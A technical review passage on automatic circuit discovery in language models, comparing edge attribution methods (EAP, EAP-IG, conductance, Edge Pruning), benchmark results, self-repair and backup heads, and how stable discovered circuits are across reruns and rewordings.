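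Even so, EAP did better overall than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand, beating it on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these hand-found circuits are imperfect, and the comparison does not test whether EAP's circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. When Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on IOI, EAP's circuits did much worse than ACDC's. EAP is most useful as a quick filter. Syed and colleagues recovered the documentation-string circuit better by running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept than by using EAP alone.

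### Integrated gradients and conductance

EAP takes the gradient only on the clean prompt, where it may be misleadingly flat. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, average it over a series of inputs between the corrupted and the clean prompt. This technique is called integrated gradients, hence the name EAP-IG. The blended inputs are mixtures of token embeddings, since half of "book" and half of "books" is meaningless as text but is a perfectly good vector. The score is

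$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

where $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the embeddings of the two prompts and $m$ is the number of steps.

In the example of the attention head, suppose the score of "book" rises evenly from 0 to 4 along the way. With five steps, EAP-IG takes the gradient at scores of 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4, and estimates a drop of 0.78, compared with EAP's estimate of 0.14 and the true value of 0.96. Each step requires its own set of gradients, so with the five steps that Hanna and colleagues chose, EAP-IG needs up to five times as much computation as EAP. The blended inputs also make KL divergence usable, because its gradient is zero only at the clean end.

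Hanna and colleagues tested circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. They looked for circuits that had 1–2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task and more faithful on many. Circuits found with exact activation-patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both.

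How edges are selected after scoring also affects a circuit's faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search because taking the top $n$ edges gave less faithful circuits. They then pruned any component left without an incoming or outgoing edge. A high-scoring edge contributes nothing to a circuit unless a path connects it to both the input and the output.

Conductance-based EAP (CEAP) changes the weights in the average. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG counts each step equally, even though an edge's activity may barely move in one step and jump in the next. Write $x^0, \dots, x^K$ for the inputs from corrupted to clean, $a^k$ for one number in the edge's activity at step $k$, and $M$ for the performance measure. The two scores are then

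$$\text{IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}, \qquad \text{conductance: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

Conductance multiplies each gradient by how far the activity moved in that step. An edge's score is the sum of these products over all the numbers the edge carries.

Wu and colleagues call conductance more principled because they prove that it has a property they name additive order preservation, which integrated gradients lacks. The property concerns cases where the performance measure is a sum of separate branches, each depending on one edge. If patching one edge changes the total more than patching another, the first edge should get the larger absolute score.

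A small example shows the difference. Let the input $x$ move from 0 to 1. Edge A carries $a = x^2$ and contributes $a^2$ to the measure, while edge B carries $b = x$ and contributes $0.8b$. Patching A costs 1 and patching B costs 0.8, so A should rank higher. With many small steps, integrated gradients multiplies A's total change of 1 by its average gradient:

$$\int_0^1 2x^2\,dx = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

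It gives B 0.8 and so ranks the two the wrong way round. Conductance gives A

$$\int_0^1 2x^2 \cdot 2x\,dx = 1$$

and also gives B 0.8. This works for any such sum, because adding up a branch's gradient along the path that its activity takes recovers the exact change in the branch.

In a real transformer, contributions interact inside softmaxes and MLP blocks, so the performance measure is not a simple sum of them. Wu and colleagues reply that the first-order approximation of any function is such a sum. That defence is weakest for gated edges, where the interaction is the main thing we want to measure. CEAP takes about as much compute as EAP-IG and finds circuits of similar faithfulness, but its circuits are usually more stable, and never clearly less stable, when the researchers resample the data.

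### Edge Pruning: learning all the edges together

Scoring edges one at a time ignores how they work in combination. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, instead learns the whole circuit at once. It freezes the model's weights and gives each edge from component $j$ to component $i$ a trainable number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, called a mask. The input to component $i$ becomes

$$\sum_j \big(z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big)$$

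where $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ in the current run and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 ablates it. Training adjusts all the masks by gradient descent to reduce the KL divergence from the full model, plus a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, masks above a cut-off such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0.

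In early trials, the method had trouble removing enough edges. Bhaskar and colleagues solved this with a second set of masks that can switch off all of a component's outgoing edges at once.

They compared the methods on IOI prompts from 30 templates, with each circuit keeping about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges. All runs used one H100:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
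| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing at random between the two names gives a divergence of 0.69. ACDC and EAP both did worse, even with circuits that are large by the standards of this literature. Edge Pruning's running time hardly grows with the number of prompts because the number of training steps was fixed.

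The method's main drawback is its memory use. Each component receives its own mixture of clean and corrupted outputs, so the model has to store every earlier output separately instead of one running sum. For CodeLlama-13B, a programming model with 3.9 million edges, the method needed 32 H100s. The circuit it found had only 1,041 edges but answered 79% of Boolean logic questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model.

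The typical failure, which is harder to detect, is a circuit that produces the right output through edges the intact model does not rely on. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the full model's computation. This is a particular concern for methods that search directly for any set of edges that produces the right output.

### What averaging over prompts hides

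Consider three edges and their effects on the logit difference:

| Edge | Effect on each prompt | Average effect | Average absolute effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 0.10 on every prompt | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Opposed | +0.6 on one template, −0.6 on another | 0 | 0.60 |
| Rare | 0.9 on a tenth of the prompts, 0 on the rest | 0.09 | 0.09 |

If the algorithm ranks edges by average effect, the opposed edge comes last. The rare edge scores slightly lower than the steady one, even though it has the largest effect of any edge on the prompts where it acts.

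Cancellation is the easier problem to fix. Wu and colleagues average the signed scores over prompts and rank edges by the absolute value of the average, so the opposed edge scores zero. Syed and colleagues describe averaging absolute scores instead, which gives that edge 0.6. However, this also raises the scores of noisy edges. An edge with no real effect but an estimation error of 0.2 in either direction would rank above the steady edge. ACDC and Edge Pruning avoid most cancellation when they use KL divergence, because a shift away from the model's prediction in either direction increases the divergence.

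Averaging absolute effects still gives a low score to an edge that matters on only a few prompts. An edge with effect $c$ on a fraction $p$ of the prompts scores $pc$, so it ranks below a steady edge with effect $s$ whenever $p < s/c$. With $c = 0.9$ and $s = 0.10$, that happens when $p$ is below about 11%. A dataset with 10% of the relevant template would leave the rare edge out, and one with 12% would rank it above the steady edge, even though the model is the same. ACDC has the same bias, since an edge that matters on a tenth of the prompts needs about ten times as large an effect on those prompts as a steady edge does to pass the same threshold.

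The usual faithfulness score does not reveal the omission because it averages over all prompts. If the full model's logit difference is 4 on every prompt and the circuit lacks only the rare edge, the circuit's average logit difference is 3.91, which gives a faithfulness of 98%. On the prompts that need the edge, its faithfulness is 78%.

Some indirect evidence suggests that mixing templates makes discovery harder. Bhaskar and colleagues found that ACDC and EAP were competitive with Edge Pruning on IOI prompts from a single template, at least for larger circuits, but fell well behind with 30 templates. They suggest that single-edge tests and linear estimates work well enough on simple tasks. The result is consistent with averaging being part of the problem, but the experiment did not separate the effect of averaging from other difficulties of the larger task.

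One remedy is to score groups of prompts separately and compare the scores before averaging them. Wu and colleagues run discovery separately for each template because they found that models tend to use different circuits for different templates. This only helps if the researcher guesses the right groups. If a rare edge responds to a class of nouns that occurs in every template, averaging within each template would still hide it.

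### Averaging over token positions

The same problem arises within a single prompt. Most automatic methods give an edge one score for all token positions, so they include it at every position or at none. When the score sums effects across positions, an edge that helps by 3 at the subject and hurts by 3 at a later noun scores zero. An edge that contributes 0.2 at each of ten positions scores 2 and ranks above an edge that contributes 1.5 at only one position.

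*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) found that about one in six of the top edges depends on how scores are combined across positions. Using EAP scores for IOI in GPT-2 small, the paper compared the top 1% of edges under a sum that allows cancellation across positions and a sum of absolute values, which does not. The two lists differed in 17.1% of their edges, while repeating the calculation on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%. Replacing the cancelling sum with each edge's largest score at any position gave a list that differed from the absolute-sum list by 17.5%, against 3.6% for the data subsets.

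Their solution, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at each position. It also adds edges between positions, which run from the key and value at an earlier token to the head's output at the current one. The EAP formula doesn't cover these because it assumes that both ends of an edge are at the same position. PEAP therefore recomputes the head's output $z_h$ with a single query, key or value corrupted, and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output:

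$$(z^*_h - z_h)^\top\, \nabla_{z_h} M$$

where $z^*_h$ is the recomputed output. This puts the corrupted key through the real softmax, so the straight-line approximation applies only to what happens after the head. In the example of "book" and "tables", it would capture the full drop from 0.96 to 0 in the head's output.

Scoring by position requires each position to play the same role in every prompt. In greater-than prompts, "war" is one token, but another prompt may have the longer "Black Plague" in its place, which shifts every later position. Haklay and colleagues use a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans such as "subject" or "start year". They add up the scores within each span and average them over prompts. People can write schemas by hand, but they also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply them. This worked best when they told it which tokens most influenced the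 answer. Without that information, it put all four digits of the start year into one span, whereas the human schema separated the century from the last two digits.

The researchers tested GPT-2 small on greater-than and IOI, and Llama-3-8B on IOI and on prompts that elicit gender bias. In all four cases, position-aware circuits matched the full model's predicted token at much smaller sizes than ordinary circuits did. On greater-than, they reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction is almost automatic, because an ordinary circuit has to include each edge at every position. When given the information about influential tokens, the language model produced schemas that did about as well as human ones.

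PEAP finds edges that act only at some positions, but it still averages each position's score over prompts. It also requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, so a schema that labels the repeated name and the other name in IOI could not cover both name orders, the variation that affected the original circuit's faithfulness. Labelling them "first name" and "second name" would fit both orders, but each span would then mix repeated and non-repeated names.

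### Keeping edges or keeping components

After choosing the edges, a researcher has to decide whether to test only those edges (edge-level evaluation) or to keep every outgoing edge of their source components too (source-level evaluation). In GPT-2 small, for example, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, and source-level evaluation keeps all of them if any one is selected. The graph has 157 components with outgoing edges (the token embeddings, 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks). If a researcher picked one edge at random from each, less than 0.5% of the total, source-level evaluation would restore the entire model, and the circuit would be perfectly faithful whichever edges were picked.

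Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect on what they call the universal core, the edges that ACDC selected in all five of the conditions they compared. They tested it on literal sequence copying and scored the share of prompts on which the correct token ranked first. Across their five Pythia models, the core scored between 0.12 and 0.62 at edge level and between 0.51 and 0.99 at source level. The gap was smallest in the 70-million-parameter model, at 0.22, and largest in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, at 0.85. A reader who saw only the source-level result for the largest model would conclude that the core is nearly sufficient for the task, but the selected edges alone solve about one prompt in eight.

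Most circuit studies reportedly keep whole components, as the original IOI study did to get its 87%. The difference between component-level and edge-level results can go either way. Miller and colleagues' edge-level test of the IOI circuit gave a higher figure than the original study.

Source-level evaluation is a reasonable way to test which heads matter, but it is close to useless for studying which connections vary with context. Two circuits that use the same heads but connect them differently become the same network under this test, so they always get the same score.

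### EAP-IG on a benchmark and on a copying task

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common set of tests for discovery methods with a public leaderboard and a private test set. Entrants submit circuits of several sizes, or scores for every component, and the benchmark computes the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, EAP-IG has the best average performance on it.

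Their own results look very different. They ran EAP-IG on the copying task and kept as many edges as ACDC had:

| Model | Edges ACDC kept | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy, same size | EAP-IG accuracy, larger circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.36 (1.5 times the edges) |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.49 (2 times) |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.58 (3 times) |
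| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.54–0.58 (3 times) |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.58–0.60 (5 times) |

The last column gives the smallest circuits that recovered at least half of the full model's accuracy. The ranges cover tests on the same kind of tokens and on other kinds. At equal circuit size, EAP-IG fails almost completely in the larger models.

Both results can be right because the benchmark adds up faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes, while the copying study compares the methods at one size, set by ACDC's own threshold. A method can therefore score well on the benchmark because of its larger circuits, even if its small ones are poor.

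The measures also differ in how they score a partly successful circuit. Faithfulness is usually based on the contrast between right and wrong answers, as in the EAP-IG paper. Accuracy in the copying study requires the right token to have a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary. Suppose the full model gives the right token a logit of 10 and the chosen wrong token 4, and the circuit gives them 7 and 3. The circuit has recovered two thirds of the logit difference, but if it gives some third token a logit of 7.5, its accuracy on that prompt is zero.

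How the circuits were assembled may also matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe EAP-IG as keeping the top $k$ edges, which can leave disconnected fragments, whereas Hanna and colleagues adopted the greedy search to get more faithful circuits. Copying should be especially sensitive to missing connections, since it depends on one head passing information to another. The best average on the benchmark also only means outperforming the other methods entered, on tasks that may suit gradient estimates better than copying does. The two evaluations differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't show which matters most. The low accuracy at small sizes is more relevant to comparing circuits across contexts, because a difference between two EAP-IG circuits means little if neither can do the task.

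Benchmarks now cover explaining circuits as well as finding them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) proposes a test of whether AI agents can work out what the components of a known circuit do.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Two strategies that worked particularly well for finding circuits were combining several methods and filtering out components whose contribution to the model's behaviour was unstable. Removing noisy estimates improves a circuit, but a filter that measures instability across prompts would also remove edges that really do act on only some prompts. Those edges matter for studying context dependence, and losing them would hardly lower an average faithfulness score.

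## Backup pathways and redundant edges

Methods that ablate edges one at a time can also miss an edge when another edge can do the same job. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy while identifying the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. To check that they had found every head that copies the right name to the output, they ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

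"Interpretability in the Wild" studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people and repeat one of their names, where the correct completion is the other name. Name Mover Heads copy that name to the output. When these heads were disabled, a repeat of the search found other heads that now wrote the name instead. The paper calls the eight strongest Backup Name Mover Heads. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like Name Mover Heads, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the last two copied the repeated name.

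Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that the network learns to work without them.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated whole layers at the last token by substituting values from other prompts.

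"The Hydra Effect" compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top-ranked token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is removed and later layers recompute their outputs. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input.

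Later layers compensated in two ways. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than in the intact model, while most other attention layers barely changed. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. Compensation was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all compensation came from the MLP blocks.

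Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, as this compensation is now generally known, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

The two responses are easy to confuse. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Ablating the layer removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3. Now suppose the MLP block contributes nothing until the layer is ablated and then adds 0.7, so the logit again falls by 0.3. Both cases count as 70% self-repair, but a new route starts to carry the answer only in the second.

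### Causes of self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of training data for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed it, but it was usually incomplete and varied enormously between tokens for the same head. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head even raised the correct logit.

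Part of this self-repair comes from normalisation. The model divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. If a head's output points the same way as the rest of the stream, ablating the head shrinks the stream, and the division then scales up everything that remains. If the correct token's logit is 10, a 2% increase adds about 0.2, which offsets two fifths of the loss from ablating a head that contributed 0.5. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia models showed self-repair, although no head or MLP comes after them. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most, but they warn against treating the figure as precise.

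They traced another part of the compensation to MLP neurons that normally oppose a head's output and do so less when the head is removed. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the strongest neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens, so the edges that compensate also depend on context.

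Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one. In their account, the compensating component already opposes the ablated one by a fixed proportion in the intact model, and ablation only removes that opposition.

They tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model they first identified one or two neurons, the core, that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the core's signal in steps. At a dose of $\lambda = 1$ the core has its normal value, at −1 it has its value on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between. They claim that a later unit $r$ contributes

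$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

to the verdict, with a fixed slope $\gamma_r$. If $\text{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, the unit contributes −1 in the intact model and 0 at $\lambda = 0$. Removing the core's signal therefore makes the unit's contribution rise by 1, although its response to the core is the same as before. A backup that switches on would contribute the same amount until the signal had fallen far enough, and then rise.

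Of 81 downstream units, mostly single neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had negative slopes, meaning they opposed the core. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two further doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could test also followed the law, and all seven had negative slopes.

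This is good evidence that much apparent repair is released opposition, at least on this task. It is weaker evidence against switches, because the lines describe averages over prompts. If a unit switched on at a different dose for each prompt, the average could still rise smoothly. The sample includes only units that write words related to truth or falsity, so it can't show how common such opposition is elsewhere in the models.

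Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. This figure and the earlier 30% do not necessarily conflict, because they are percentages of different quantities, measured on different tasks and components.

### Two toy gates

The consequences for circuit discovery are clearest in a toy circuit where components A and B both feed C. A and B each send 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Researchers can patch a corrupted value into a clean run (noising) or a clean value into a corrupted run (denoising).

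| Experiment | C outputs the larger input | C outputs the smaller input | C outputs the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Noise A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In this example, C takes its inputs from A and B. If C outputs the larger input, it works like a logical OR gate, and only denoising finds A and B. If C outputs the smaller input, it works like an AND gate, and only noising finds them. If C outputs the sum, both methods find them.

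Denoising can also make a circuit look smaller than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's clean output restores the answer, because the neuron received both words in the clean run. Restoring only the head's output does not. Noising, in contrast, finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings.

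Running both tests distinguishes the cases, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes combining the tests to recover complete gates. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) identified all three kinds of gate among the components that ACDC selected for IOI. The OR gates usually connected components in nearby layers, while the AND gates almost always combined components with different roles.

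Real backups are rarely perfect OR gates. If a backup restores 70% of a head's contribution, noising the head still reveals the other 30%. Rushing and Nanda argue that this is usually enough for circuit discovery, because a few components matter far more than the rest and would stand out even at a fraction of their true effect. Circuit discovery is less reliable for borderline components.

### Why pruning returns different circuits

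In the circuit where C outputs the larger input, a greedy pruning algorithm like ACDC always keeps the edge it tests last. If it tests A's edge first, the output stays at max(0, 1) = 1, so it removes the edge. When it then tests B's edge, the output falls to max(0, 0) = 0, so it keeps that one. Testing in the opposite order leaves A's edge instead. Both pruned circuits reproduce the clean output perfectly.

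Small differences in the data can also change which edge the algorithm keeps, even when the testing order is fixed. Suppose the algorithm tests A first and removes an edge if the output falls by less than 0.05. In one sample of prompts, A averages 1 and B averages 0.96. Removing A's edge lowers the output by 0.04, so the algorithm removes it and keeps B's. In another sample, B averages 0.94. Removing A's edge now lowers the output by 0.06, so the algorithm keeps it. Removing B's edge then leaves the output unchanged, so the algorithm removes it. The same model therefore yields two circuits with no edge in common.

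If a circuit needs just one edge from each of ten redundant pairs, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally good circuits of ten edges each. Two runs that select the same edge from five of the pairs share only 5 of the 15 distinct edges they find, a Jaccard index of 0.33, even though each circuit is sufficient for the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues propose that this kind of redundancy is why reruns on Pythia models return different but interchangeable circuits.

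A faithfulness test does not reveal whether a circuit omits backup pathways. Wang and colleagues also built a smaller IOI circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of their complete circuit, which was off by 0.46. The omission showed only when they removed the same heads from both the smaller circuit and the full model, and the full model's performance fell much less.

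In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured redundancy in networks small enough to check every possibility. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Of its subnetworks, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. The researchers also found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read the neurons in each of these subnetworks as logic gates.

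Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit did not show which of two candidate algorithms for XOR the network used. The researchers looked for neurons whose values matched each algorithm's intermediate steps, including when they intervened on those values. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

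Even perfect faithfulness therefore does not single out one mechanism. These numbers are probably a poor guide to language models, because XOR has only four input combinations and is easy to reproduce. The search also did not require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may be others with unnecessary components added. However, Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

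One stricter standard they discuss would require a causal reason for leaving components out. In the OR gate, a researcher who kept only B's edge would also have to test A's edge, and would find that it could replace B's. The two pruned circuits would then no longer be rival explanations, because the full explanation is that either edge is enough.

### Telling a backup from a context-dependent edge

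Telling the two apart takes two measurements on each prompt: the edge's effect in the intact model, and its effect once the main route is gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this comparison into a score for attention heads. For a set $S$ of primary heads and a candidate $u$,

$$\text{score}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated alone})$$

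where $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much ablating $u$ changes the model's output, averaged over prompts. They prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head on any score computed from that head's activity, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model.

They tested the score on the IOI backups. Ablating the three Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, but ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The new score ranked a random backup above a random other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact model and 76.7% for the best from the ablated model alone. When they instead ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the score depends on which heads are ablated. The test somewhat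 favours this method because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by their influence after ablation.

Gong and colleagues also removed the Name Mover Heads while holding the highest-scoring heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell sharply, so the change in those heads accounts for much of the repair. The experiment does not show whether the heads switch on or respond in fixed proportion, because holding their outputs constant prevents both.

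Combining the two measurements gives four basic patterns:

| Effect in the intact model | Effect after ablating the main route | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None on any prompt | None | Irrelevant on these prompts |
| None on any prompt | Large | Backup or redundant edge |
| Large on some prompts only | Similar on each prompt | Context-dependent edge |
| Large on some prompts only | Large on other prompts too | Both |

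The second row covers both dormant backups and redundant edges that are already active. In the OR gate, A and B both send 1 in the intact model, yet ablating either one alone has no effect. Under the score, each would therefore count as the other's backup, although neither is dormant. To distinguish the two cases, researchers also need to look at what each edge carries before any ablation. The four backup heads that already resembled Name Mover Heads may be closer to active redundancy than to dormant backup.

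Several routes can also be active at once without any ablation. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. On questions about invented categories, Llama-2 7B had parallel pathways for writing the answer, some drawing on the question and others on the steps it had already generated. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), these pathways converge in later layers. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) adds that models can reach the right answer despite an internal mistake in an early step, which suggests that one route can sometimes produce the answer without another. Confirming that would require ablating the two routes separately and together.

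The choice of prompts matters as much as the ablations. Rushing and Nanda found cases in more general text where the Backup Name Mover Heads move names in the intact model. These heads act as backups on IOI prompts, but across a wider range of text their activity depends on context. The heads also moved names on IOI prompts when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read.

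Rushing and Nanda suggest that backup heads respond to the same cue as the earlier heads, which usually remove it after acting on it. If so, a backup is an ordinary context-dependent pathway whose context includes the earlier heads' output. Anecdotally, previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired, so this explanation probably doesn't apply to every head.

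## How many edges recur across reruns and rewordings

Because models contain redundant edges, a discovery algorithm can return different circuits from the same model. Several groups have measured how much the circuits differ by running discovery many times and counting shared edges. Some draw a new sample of similar prompts, which tests whether the circuit depends on the particular names or nouns in the dataset. Others reword the prompts, which tests whether it depends on the sentence pattern. The effects of resampling and rewording need to be separated, because a difference between two wordings is little evidence that the wording matters if resampling alone changes the circuit just as much.

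### What to compare an overlap with

Two random circuits of 100 edges in a graph of 10,000 edges share about one edge on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.005. Almost any real result is higher.

The chance level rises with circuit size. If two random circuits each contain a fraction $f$ of the edges, their expected index is about $f/(2-f)$, which is 0.03 for circuits with 5% of the edges and 0.11 for circuits with 20%. The chance level is also higher for components than for edges. GPT-2 small has 157 components with outgoing edges, and two random sets of 50 would share about 16, for an index of 0.19. CircuitKIT, a toolkit for circuit discovery, reports component-level stability of 0.80 to 0.92 across random seeds. Those scores can't be compared with the edge-level scores below because two circuits can use the same heads but connect them differently.

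Random selection is a weak baseline even for edges. Some edges probably matter for almost any text, so circuits for unrelated tasks will share more edges than randomly selected circuits do. The overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks is a better baseline, but only one of the studies below reports it.

### Drawing the prompts again

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They measured the effects of single edges in GPT-2 small on two tasks, greater-than and indirect object identification (IOI). When they ablated each edge exactly, the standard deviation of its effect across prompts was often about half the mean. An edge would vary this much if it acted with equal strength on 80% of prompts and not at all on the rest, but ordinary differences in strength would also produce this variation.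 With edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates the effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over 100 prompts reduces this noise tenfold, so an edge with a large effect should be selected every time. Edges near the cut-off are likely to be selected in some runs but not others.

The researchers then ran EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients version of EAP, on three kinds of varied data. They made 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts with replacement from the original set, generated new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits:

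| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
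| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

On the five rows with all three values, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise, but this is doubtful because a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a fresh sample of the same size. The gap between the first two columns probably comes from something other than sampling noise, such as the size or content of the datasets. The circuits' error rates also support this explanation. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit's answer differed from the model's on 66% of prompts with the bootstrap data but on only 15% with the new datasets.

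The comparison between new datasets and paraphrases looks fairer, and in that comparison rewording made little difference on average. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study to support the claim that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically, but in the version published in 2026, paraphrases gave the highest average overlap.

Many of these circuits are also very small. In a separate comparison of settings, the IOI circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between 3 and 12 edges, out of 386,713. The index exaggerates small changes in circuits this small, because two seven-edge circuits that differ by one edge score only 0.75. GPT-2 small's perfect score on the agreement task comes from a circuit with one edge.

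The choice of edges in the Llama circuits hardly affected how closely they matched the model. Five settings that all used corrupted-prompt values for the ablated edges gave five different IOI circuits, yet all five disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts and had the same KL divergence to two digits. Most likely, the circuits contain so few edges that they barely affect the output, which then depends almost entirely on the ablated edges. If so, the instability mostly reflects the discovery procedure at these settings rather than how Llama solves the task.

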